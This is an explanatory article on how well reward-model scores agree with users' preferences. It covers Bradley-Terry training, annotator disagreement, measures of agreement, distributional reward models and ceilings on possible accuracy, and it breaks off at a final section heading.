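# Reward models as proxies for user preference: how closely their scores agree with what different users prefer

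## What a reward model predicts and how it is compared with people

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers of AI chatbots use it in place of human judgment because training a language model can involve scoring far more responses than people could read. Its usefulness depends on how closely its scores agree with people's preferences. People often disagree, so a measurement of that agreement depends on whose preferences it uses and how it handles their differences.

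### From preference pairs to a score

The basic data are preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response someone preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The label marks the second answer as preferred.

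*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected such pairs for an early assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text task they liked. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one or, in separate conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. Workers could also mark how strong each preference was, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as either-or choices of equal weight. At one stage, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. When the researchers labelled about 320 pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by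 chance.

To turn labels into scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance. A difference of about 2.9 gives a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the labels in the dataset. Most pairs carry a single label, so a unanimous choice and a narrow one can look identical in training.

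The formula uses only the difference between scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the result, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Comparing raw scores across prompts is risky for the same reason, since training only compares responses to the same prompt.

Some reward models write out a judgment instead of returning only a number. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, calls these models generative and those that return only a number discriminative. A generative reward model, which many papers call an LLM judge, may be an ordinary language model instructed to judge or one trained further for judging. The order of the two responses can affect its verdict, so the benchmark runs every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and averages the results.

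### Uses of the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the kinds of response that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a broad test of reward models, lists other uses. Developers rank a model's outputs and keep the best for further training. They also use best-of-N when answering prompts, where the language model writes N responses to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-N doesn't change the language model, and its result depends only on which response scores highest. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, so exaggerating the top response's lead can harm training without changing which response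 best-of-N returns.

Researchers also use reward models to compare language models without asking people to judge every answer. *DualEval* (2026), one such method, checked two reward models against human votes. On 376 general-purpose answer pairs with a clear human winner, its proprietary reward model agreed with the vote 74% of the time, and a public one agreed 60% of the time.

Reward models have had a narrower role in training since 2022. For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes using an LLM judge to mark each response against a written list of criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model family, describes training without conventional reward models, which return only a score. For tasks without a checkable answer, the language model being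 trained also acts as the generative reward model, guided by written criteria and a small set of human annotations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another recent model, describes training that still uses human preference feedback, alongside checkable answers. Whether a judge returns a score or a written assessment, developers still need to check whose preferences its verdicts match.

### What a score can be checked against

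Reward models are most often compared with one annotator's label, the same kind of data they were trained on. A more informative comparison is with the population share, the fraction of a group who prefer response A to response B. A personalised assistant would instead need to match the individual user's choice, regardless of what others prefer.

Suppose ten users compare the same two responses and six prefer A, while a reward model gives A a 95% chance of being preferred. The model is right if it is judged against the majority, but 35 percentage points too high if it is judged against the share of users who prefer A. For the four users who prefer B, it is wrong. If the test set has a label from only one of the ten users, picked at random, the model has a 60% chance of being marked correct on this pair. A second reward model that gave A a 60% chance would match the share exactly, but it would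 score the same as the first when judged against the majority, the four users who prefer B, or the random label.

Most large datasets have only one vote per pair of responses. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a test from 16,038 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes. The votes came from 6,120 people, a far broader group than Anthropic's 20 or so prolific workers. But each pair has one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt, so the data don't show what share of people would prefer each response.

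Estimating the share of people who prefer one response to another requires several people to judge each pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assembled four public datasets that allow this. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries and had at least ten people judge the responses to each of more than 2,500 prompts. Even with ten people, a 60% share has a standard error of about 15 points, so a 10-point gap between model and share on one pair could easily be due to chance, while a 35-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

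A single user's choices can also change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. They made the same choice 74% of the time when they had first marked a response "much better", and 59% of the time when they had marked it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but one would expect stronger preferences to be more consistent. This inconsistency means that some of a reward model's apparent errors about a person are cases where the person would have answered differently on another day. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the usual pipeline relies on the assumptions that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. It argues that these assumptions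 hold to varying degrees, and that researchers lack the tools to tell how well they hold for a given label.

### Measures of agreement

The choice of statistic matters about as much as the choice of target. In the invented figures below, pair 3 is the earlier six-out-of-ten pair.

| Pair | Users who prefer A | Reward model's probability for A | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 9 |
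| 2 | 80% | 97% | 17 |
| 3 | 60% | 95% | 35 |
| 4 | 55% | 94% | 39 |

Pairwise accuracy is the percentage of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Against the majorities in the table, this model scores 100%. Against one randomly chosen user per pair, it would average 71%, the highest average possible for any model that gives a single verdict per pair. Accuracy ignores confidence, so a 51% prediction and a 99% prediction count the same. Tests also often leave out close comparisons. Frick and colleagues and *DualEval* exclude ties, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on the "much better" choices. This is reasonable if the aim is a clean signal, but it probably removes many of the pairs on which people are most divided. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, adds a stricter measure called best-of-N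 accuracy, which requires the preferred response to outscore every alternative.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.99 even though the model is badly overconfident, because adding a constant to all the numbers in a set, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the correlation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers are, uses Pearson correlation to compare reward scores with average human ratings. An average rating, like a share, is a population-level target, so a high correlation with it does not show how well the scores fit any one rater.

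Spearman rank correlation does the same for the order of the numbers and ignores the distances between them. In the table it is 1. Researchers often apply it to whole systems instead of single responses. Frick and colleagues rank 20 language models by reward score and by human vote and compare the two rankings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how reward models rank on its test with how they rank in actual use. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out in such rankings.

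Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between prediction and share, here 25 points. It doesn't measure the direction of the errors or whether the model ranks the pairs correctly. A useless model that answered 50% every time would have an error of only 21 points on these four pairs, lower than that of the model in the table.

A reward model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often people make each choice. Among pairs where it gives A about 95%, for example, people should choose A about 95% of the time. The model in the table is not calibrated, because it gives A an average of 96% where users choose A 71% of the time. Bai and colleagues checked calibration by plotting accuracy against the difference in scores and comparing the curve with the Bradley-Terry formula. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the formula closely, and those trained on helpful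 and harmless data together were slightly underconfident. But calibration doesn't measure whether a model can tell pairs apart. If the two responses come in random order, a model that gives 50% every time is perfectly calibrated. Calibration is also measured on averages, so a model that gives A 75% on two pairs passes if 60% of people choose A in one and 90% in the other, even though it is 15 points off on both.

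A generative reward model that only picks a winner does not give a probability. Researchers can test how accurate its verdicts are, but to compare it with the share of people who prefer each response, they need another way to get a number from it.

### Ambiguous prompts and the claim of weak agreement

An ambiguous prompt allows several good answers because it is open-ended or leaves out what the user wants. Malik and colleagues use "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and no obvious reason to score red above green. Zhang and colleagues give a harder case, in which a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but the message doesn't show which this user wants. Most people would be indifferent between good answers to the rainbow prompt, while the message about loss can split them into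 groups with opposite preferences. A model that gives each response a single score cannot match both groups' preferences, however well developers train it.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) claims that reward models "correlate weakly with user preferences" when a prompt has several correct answers or when two responses are near-paraphrases. The researchers tested one reward model on 150 pairs of responses. To measure user preferences, they asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response, then averaged the estimates. They compared these estimated population shares with the reward model's output mainly by Pearson correlation. The study did not directly test whether a reward model can predict what a specific user will choose, so neither success nor failure at that task would contradict its claim.

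Whether agreement is weak therefore depends on the users, the prompts and the measure. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of users as the central statistical problem. Researchers must decide whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's, or a compromise that is robust to disagreement. This choice can change the result even when every label is made carefully. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared expert annotators with crowdworkers on the same items and found that the two groups' majorities chose opposite winners in about 9% of comparisons. Both groups still ranked the six language models in the same order, although the paper acknowledges that six models leave little room for rankings to differ. A reward model that matched the experts' majority perfectly would contradict the crowdworkers' majority in those comparisons, and the disagreement would not be visible in the model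 ranking.

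## How training turns divided opinion into one score

The Bradley-Terry formula does not require people to agree. Suppose many users vote on responses A and B, a share p of them choose A, and a developer trains a reward model on every vote. If the model gives A a probability q of being preferred, its average loss per vote (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −p log(q) − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

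The loss is lowest when q equals p. Since q depends only on the difference between the two scores, the best-fitting difference is

r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p))

which is the natural logarithm of the odds that a user chooses A. A 6–4 split gives odds of 1.5 and a score gap of about 0.4. A 9–1 split gives a gap of about 2.2, and an even split gives no gap. So with enough votes, and a model flexible enough to fit them, the scores preserve the population share, and anyone can recover it by putting the gap back into the formula.

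Developers who collect several labels per pair often discard the information about how those labels split. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says the standard practice is to take the majority vote and train on that one label. A 6–4 split and a 9–1 split then both produce the same training label as a unanimous vote. With p equal to 1, the log odds are infinite, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. The gap stops growing only because training ends or something else in the setup limits it.

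In practice a reward model uses one set of parameters for thousands of pairs, so it can't fit each label separately, and the labels on similar pairs partly average out. Majority voting still exaggerates agreement. If 60% of a population prefer A, the majority among five randomly chosen annotators will favour A about 68% of the time. If 80% prefer A, that rises to about 94%. Using more annotators per pair increases the exaggeration, even though it should give a better picture of how divided people are. A dataset with one vote per pair avoids the problem, since each vote is a random draw from the population's opinions. The model then has to estimate how divided people are from single votes on many similar pairs.

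### How often annotators disagree, and why

The effect of majority voting depends on how many pairs divide people. Zhang and Wang's team (not the Zhang and Milli team behind the five-country comparisons) obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets whose creators had previously released only pooled labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who chose a response or a tie and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators. Its annotators rated the two responses separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. The researchers also restored the high-disagreement pairs that the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

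Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs met this definition, which is fairly loose because one strong vote for A and one slight vote for B are enough. In only 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs did some annotators significantly prefer A and others significantly prefer B. On this stricter count, HelpSteer2 instead looks like the more divided dataset.

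The researchers also report weighted kappa, which measures agreement between annotators beyond what chance would produce and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The value is low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories alike. Their agreement was moderate (unweighted kappa just under 0.6). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

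| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task: each response fits a valid reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format: paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity: how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
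| Refusals on grounds of capability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, invented facts and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed things to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. In another pair, an underspecified prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The safety categories are probably larger in MultiPref because it includes prompts that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote to provoke bad behaviour.

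Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement is not the simple noise that reward modelling usually assumes. They estimate that over 75% of disagreements are influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. The table supports the claim that annotators had sensible grounds to disagree in most of these pairs. But the researchers identified the causes through their own reading, which can't show whether the same annotator would make the same choice again. People sometimes reverse their choices after a few days, so some of the disagreement over length or format may still be noise, even where there is a good reason for it.

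This way of counting diverging pairs requires more than one label per pair. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of ambiguity in a dataset with only one label per pair, the 160,800 pairs that Anthropic released from its early assistant. They tested a small public reward model (435 million parameters) on these pairs, which had been used to train it. The model scored the human-preferred response higher in 74% of pairs and contradicted the label in the other 26%. An earlier version that had not trained on the pairs matched the label in 57%. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version matched the label and the later one did not.

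These contradictions were more common when the rejected response had good qualities, such as being helpful or harmless, when the preferred response had bad ones, and when the two were very similar. Revel and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to mark every response as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73% of pairs, both responses got the same marks, and when the researchers read examples themselves, they often could not tell the two apart either. Where the marks favored one response, they agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model had also agreed with it, but in only 34% of the pairs where both had contradicted it.

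The 73% figure probably overstates the ambiguity, because two responses can both be helpful while one is clearly better. With only one label per pair, no one can tell whether a label reflects carelessness, an unusual taste, or a question that splits the population evenly. The researchers accept that either noisy labels or an inaccurate reward model could explain the contradictions on similar pairs. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers more often than this reward model did, so its contradictions are weak evidence that it learned badly.

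### What reward models do with divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would score two responses far apart when people agree on which is better and close together when they disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and running them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. They trained each kind of model twice, once on pooled labels and once on every annotator's label. They then recorded the difference between the higher and lower scores in each pair, so the figures measure how strongly the model favors one response, regardless of whether that choice is right.

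For Bradley-Terry models, the researchers expressed the gap as the probability that the higher-scored response is preferred. On MultiPref, the model trained on pooled labels gave an average probability of 79% where annotators agreed on a winner and 66% where most called a tie. Training on every vote lowered these averages to 67% and 58%. On HelpSteer2 they fell less, from 75% to 72% and from 67% to 63%. Training on every vote therefore narrows the gaps, as expected from the algebra, but it does so on agreed pairs too. The researchers report that the gaps on diverging pairs remained similar to those on agreed pairs even after this training.

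They also trained a regression model to predict the 1-to-5 helpfulness rating directly, and tested an LLM judge that could pick a winner or declare a tie. The table includes the regression model trained on pooled ratings. "Strongly diverging" pairs are those where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

| Model and measure | Agreed winner | Agreed tie | All diverging | Strongly diverging |
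|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression model, HelpSteer2: average score gap | 1.57 | 0.86 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| LLM judge, MultiPref: pairs given a winner | 73% | 43% | 74% | 76% |
| LLM judge, HelpSteer2: pairs given a winner | 65% | 52% | 57% | 65% |

The LLM judge picked a winner about as often on strongly divided pairs as on agreed ones. The regression model was somewhat less decisive when people disagreed. Its score gap on all diverging pairs was about halfway between its gap on pairs people agreed were ties and its gap on pairs where they agreed on a winner. But the gap was larger on strongly diverging pairs, where one would want more caution. Two much larger public reward models were also fairly decisive on MultiPref ties. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave the higher-scoring response a 76% chance of being preferred on agreed ties, compared with 84% on pairs with an agreed winner.

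The algebra at the start of the section applies to pairs for which the model has many votes. In this test, the model was trained on only a few votes for each of thousands of pairs, then had to predict whether two unfamiliar responses would divide people. Keeping every vote doesn't solve this harder problem.

Single scores also can't distinguish indifference from an even split between strong opposite preferences, because the best score gap is zero in both cases. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response. Their mean-variance model predicts the average and spread of a bell curve for each response, and treats each annotator's opinion as a draw from that curve. If the draws for two responses differ by less than 0.5, the model counts a tie. A difference between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger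 is a significant one. Training makes the predicted proportions of these outcomes match those among the annotators. If two responses have equal averages, narrow spreads should then produce mostly ties, and wide spreads should produce strong preferences in both directions.

The researchers measured how well each model identified strongly diverging pairs using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen strongly diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a smaller score gap as a sign of disagreement. For the mean-variance model, they considered the gap between the averages relative to the spreads.

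| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, pooled labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The rating classifier predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5, and a high chance of 1s and 5s counts as a sign of disagreement. Training it requires individual ratings, so the researchers could train it only on HelpSteer2. The best distributional model beats the ordinary ones by about 0.16 on each dataset, and the mean-variance model does so with no loss of accuracy. An earlier mean-variance method, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, was worse at detecting disagreement and only 53% accurate on MultiPref, so the graded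 labels seem to matter.

The gain of 0.16 is less impressive than it sounds, because the ordinary models did worse than guessing. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote had an AUROC of 0.438. Reversing the rule, so that a large gap signals disagreement, would have given 0.562, only about 0.05 below the mean-variance model. With an AUROC of 0.615, the mean-variance model still ranks the two pairs in the wrong order 38% of the time. It might help a developer choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but it is too weak to replace them. A wide spread also doesn't show which response a particular user prefers. Predicting that requires calibration to individual raters.

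Decisive judging can also penalise reasonable ways of handling disagreement. Where annotators were split between a response that complied with a risky request and one that refused, the LLM judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. On underspecified prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.9 to those that asked the user to clarify. Zhang and colleagues then used their rating classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge. The judge preferred the compliant response in all 21 cases of complying versus refusing. Responses that asked for clarification lost on five of the six underspecified prompts that had one. These samples are small, but the preference is consistent. A developer who followed the benchmark would train a model to avoid refusing or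 asking questions, even where many users wanted that.

### Why the pooled vote can misstate the average preference

Even a reward model that recovers the population share exactly may rank two responses differently from the average preference. A vote records which response someone prefers but not how much they care. Suppose 70% of users favour A by 1 unit and 30% favour B by 3 units, where a unit is a score difference of 1 in the Bradley-Terry formula. The average preference, or average utility, is

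0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

so B is ahead by 0.2. The formula treats votes as noisy. A user who favours A by 1 unit votes for it 73.1% of the time, and one who favours B by 3 units still votes for A 4.7% of the time. A's share of the votes is therefore

0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6%

and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all these votes scores A about 0.1 higher than B. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use an example of this kind to show how far the two can come apart. If the minority favoured B by 30 units instead of 3, average utility would favour B by 8.3, but A would still get 51.2% of the votes. Once someone is almost certain to vote for B, caring more about it has hardly any further effect on the data.

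Aouad and colleagues show that standard training in effect takes a weighted average of users' preferences, at least when the differences between the compared responses follow a normal distribution. A user's weight depends on the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is the chance that the user picks the first response. This average is largest for users who are about equally likely to pick either response. In the example, p(1 − p) is about 0.20 for a user who favours A by 1 unit and 0.045 for one who favours B by 3, so the user with the weaker preference counts more than four times as much.

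Their remedy, the sign estimator, replaces the standard loss, which depends on how much probability the model gave to each vote, with a count of the votes that the model's ranking gets wrong. That count is hard to minimise directly, so in practice the researchers use a smooth approximation to it. They prove that the sign estimator recovers the order of average utilities if users' differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every group that likes a response more than average by some amount, an equally large group likes it less by the same amount. Under that condition, the response with the higher average utility also gets most of the votes.

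The 70–30 example doesn't meet the condition. The majority's preference is 1.2 units further towards A than the average of −0.2, and the minority's is 2.8 units further towards B. A still gets 52.6% of the votes, so the sign estimator would also rank A first. No method could do better from these votes alone, because a population in which every user favoured A by about 0.1 would produce the same 52.6%. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and cite a proof that average utility cannot always be recovered from comparisons.

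The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs. Standard training ranked the responses differently from the group's average utility in 11.6% of pairs, compared with 8.2% for the sign estimator. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between people, the figures rose to 18.2% and 11.2%. They did not force these differences to be symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some violation of its main assumption. But a language model simulated the users' preferences, and it is still unknown whether the improvement holds for real votes.

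Average utility may also be the wrong target. The calculation treats a user who chooses very consistently as someone who cares a lot, but a person can reliably prefer shorter answers without minding much when they get a long one. The sign estimator is designed only to get the order right, so its score gaps no longer correspond to population shares. A developer who wants to know what share of users prefer A would do better using the standard loss on every vote.

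### How the choice of responses changes the scores

A Bradley-Terry model can match whatever share of people prefers one response to another when there are only two responses. With three or more, it may be unable to match the share for every pair, because the scores for responses A and B also have to fit how each compares with a third response, C. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when it can't, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the developer sampled for comparison.

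Suppose 55% of users prefer A to B, and C is a copy of B with a small mistake in it. Then perhaps 90% prefer B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C, because many of the people who like B's approach still like it with the mistake. These figures are possible even if every user ranks the three responses consistently. If the developer only compares A with B, the model scores A higher and correctly predicts that 55% of users prefer it. If the developer collects equal numbers of votes on all three pairs, B's large margin over C raises its score so much that the best-fitting model scores B above A and predicts that 57% of users prefer B to A, when only 45% do. Users' opinions are the same in both cases, and collecting more votes in the same proportions would not correct the error.

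This matters in RLHF because the sampled responses usually come from the language model in training. As that model improves, it produces different responses, and a reward model fitted to the new comparisons may score an old pair differently. Munos and colleagues propose training a model that reads both responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. If this model is flexible enough and is fitted to individual votes with unlimited data, it recovers the share of the population that prefers the first response for every pair it has seen, however the developer chose the pairs. With limited data, its predictions can still depend on the sampling, because it will be less accurate on the kinds of pair it rarely saw.

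But a model that predicts every share correctly may not provide a ranking. In one of their examples, the population has three equal groups, and two-thirds of people prefer the second response to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. A Bradley-Terry model would give all three responses the same score and predict 50% for each pair, an error of 17 points every time. The pairwise model would get every share right, but best-of-N would have no top response to return. Munos and colleagues would have the language model give each response a third of the time. If one group were slightly smaller, a system trained to maximise the Bradley-Terry score would instead give everyone the same response, and a small change in group sizes could change which response that was.

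## How much agreement is possible when people disagree

A reward model that scores responses the same way for every user can at best match the majority preference on each pair, so disagreement among users limits its accuracy. Correlations with average human ratings are also limited, and these limits depend on how divided people are, how many people judged each response, and which comparisons the researchers kept.

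### The ceiling for a single vote

Let p be the share of users who prefer A. A model that picks A matches a random user with probability p, and one that picks B does so with probability 1 − p. The agreement ceiling, the best accuracy that any single predictor could reach, is therefore

ceiling = max(p, 1 − p)

Two random users agree if both prefer A or both prefer B, which happens with probability

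agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| Users who prefer A | Two random users agree | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, because it can match the majority's preference every time, while a randomly chosen person is sometimes in the minority.

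Researchers have often assumed that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. This was the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016). *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used simulations to argue against it. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the lowest possible error against a random annotator, for labels of any kind, as exactly one minus the share of annotators who choose the most popular label.

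In practice, researchers rarely know p for each pair, but they often report the average agreement between people, a. That is enough to put the ceiling within a range:

a ≤ ceiling ≤ 1/2 + √((a − 1/2) / 2)

If m is the larger share on one pair, agreement on that pair is m² + (1 − m)², which equals 1/2 + 2(m − 1/2)². Solving for m gives the upper limit, the expression on the right. If every pair is divided to the same degree, this is the ceiling for the whole dataset. If some pairs are more divided than others, the ceiling is lower, because the square root curve flattens as agreement rises, so the average of its values is below its value at the average agreement.

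The lower limit holds because the minority share, 1 − m, is never larger than m. Replacing one factor of (1 − m)² with m therefore cannot lower the total m² + (1 − m)², and the result, m² + (1 − m)m, equals m. Agreement equals the ceiling only on pairs where users are unanimous or evenly split.

The same calculation applies when one person answers the same question twice. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time. If their two answers were independent, the maximum accuracy for predicting their individual choices would be between 68% and 80%. Participants who remembered their first answer would have looked more consistent than they were.

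### Expert judgments of research reports

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained a language model to write a weighted list of criteria for each research question. Another language model scores reports against the list, so the two together act as a reward model. Three experts, from a group of 16 with at least a master's degree, judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. On average, two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. The best version of the system picked the report the experts preferred in 65.68% of test pairs, compared with about 60% for OpenAI's GPT-5 judging the pairs directly.

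By the formula, the ceiling on agreement with a single expert's vote is between 71.4% and 82.7%. Lv and colleagues call 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels, and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than from the model's limitations. But the ceiling is that low only if all such experts would agree on 43% of pairs and split exactly evenly on the other 57%.

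The range is even wider for this test because its labels are majority votes. If a share m of experts prefers the more popular report, a majority of three experts favours it with probability 3m² − 2m³, which is about 90% when m is 80%. The table gives three invented distributions of opinion that would each produce the observed 71.4% agreement.

| Quantity | All pairs unanimous or evenly split | Half the pairs split 95–5, half 61–39 | Every pair split 83–17 |
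|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling against one expert | 71.4% | 77.9% | 82.7% |
| Ceiling against a majority of three | 71.4% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Another expert's expected agreement with that majority | 71.4% | 73.9% | 77.5% |

The system's accuracy of 65.7% is therefore 6 to 26 points below the ceiling. Disagreement among experts could account for anywhere from 23% to 83% of its errors, so the claim that ambiguous pairs cause most of them may be true, but the agreement rate doesn't establish it. The system's accuracy is also 6 to 12 points lower than another expert's would be expected to be. With about 570 test pairs, its accuracy has a standard error of 2 points.

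Three votes per pair aren't enough to tell which column's distribution is most accurate, because all three distributions predict that three experts will be unanimous on about 57% of pairs, close to the observed 57.8%. A fourth vote would help a little, since four experts would be unanimous on 50% of pairs under the first column's distribution and 47% under the last.

Averaging the larger observed share in each pair tends to overstate how much agreement is possible, because small groups often look more united than the population they come from. If three people judge a pair on which the population is evenly split, the larger share will average 75%. Here, counting a 3–0 vote as 100% and a 2–1 vote as 67% gives an average of about 86%, which is higher than the formula allows for a single vote.

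Inoshita studied a dataset of emotion labels with about 3.4 annotators per text. Estimates of the lowest possible error for choosing among seven emotion categories ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the method. Estimates of how much of one classifier's error was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, which is impossible. Inoshita's checks supported only the claim that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable. Some of the disagreement also comes from careless labels, which can make a task look more ambiguous than it is.

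### What happens to ties

People often think two responses are equally good, and how these ties are counted can change a reward model's accuracy a great deal. Suppose a user compares 100 pairs, prefers one response in 60 of them, and calls the other 40 ties. A reward model scores the preferred response higher in 48 of the 60. It almost never gives two responses the same score, so it almost always picks a winner, even when the user sees a tie. Its accuracy is 80% if the ties are excluded and 48% if they are all counted as errors.

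| Treatment of the 40 ties | Model's accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% | 100% |
| Make the user choose, assuming a random choice | 68% | 80% |
| Count them all as errors | 48% | 60% |

The last column assumes that the 60 clear preferences are perfectly predictable. Every row uses the same model and the same user opinions, so a model that scores 80% on a test without ties and one that scores 68% on a test with forced choices can be equally good.

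Frick and colleagues leave ties out, as does *DualEval*. Lv and colleagues required their experts to pick a winner because, when pilot studies allowed ties, the borderline pairs were the noisiest part of the data. Forced choices keep close comparisons in the test, but they lower both the agreement between experts and the highest score models can be expected to reach. Lv and colleagues had already made the comparisons difficult by keeping only the two best reports for each question.

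Models can produce ties too, especially generative reward models that give marks out of ten. Lv and colleagues count ties as errors. Under that rule, a model that tied on 20% of pairs and was right on 60% of the rest would have an accuracy of 48%, or 58% if ties got half credit. Counting ties as errors might explain why a fixed list of general criteria scored 48.8% in their test, just below the 50% expected from guessing, although a difference that small could also be due to chance.

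### How the number of raters limits a correlation

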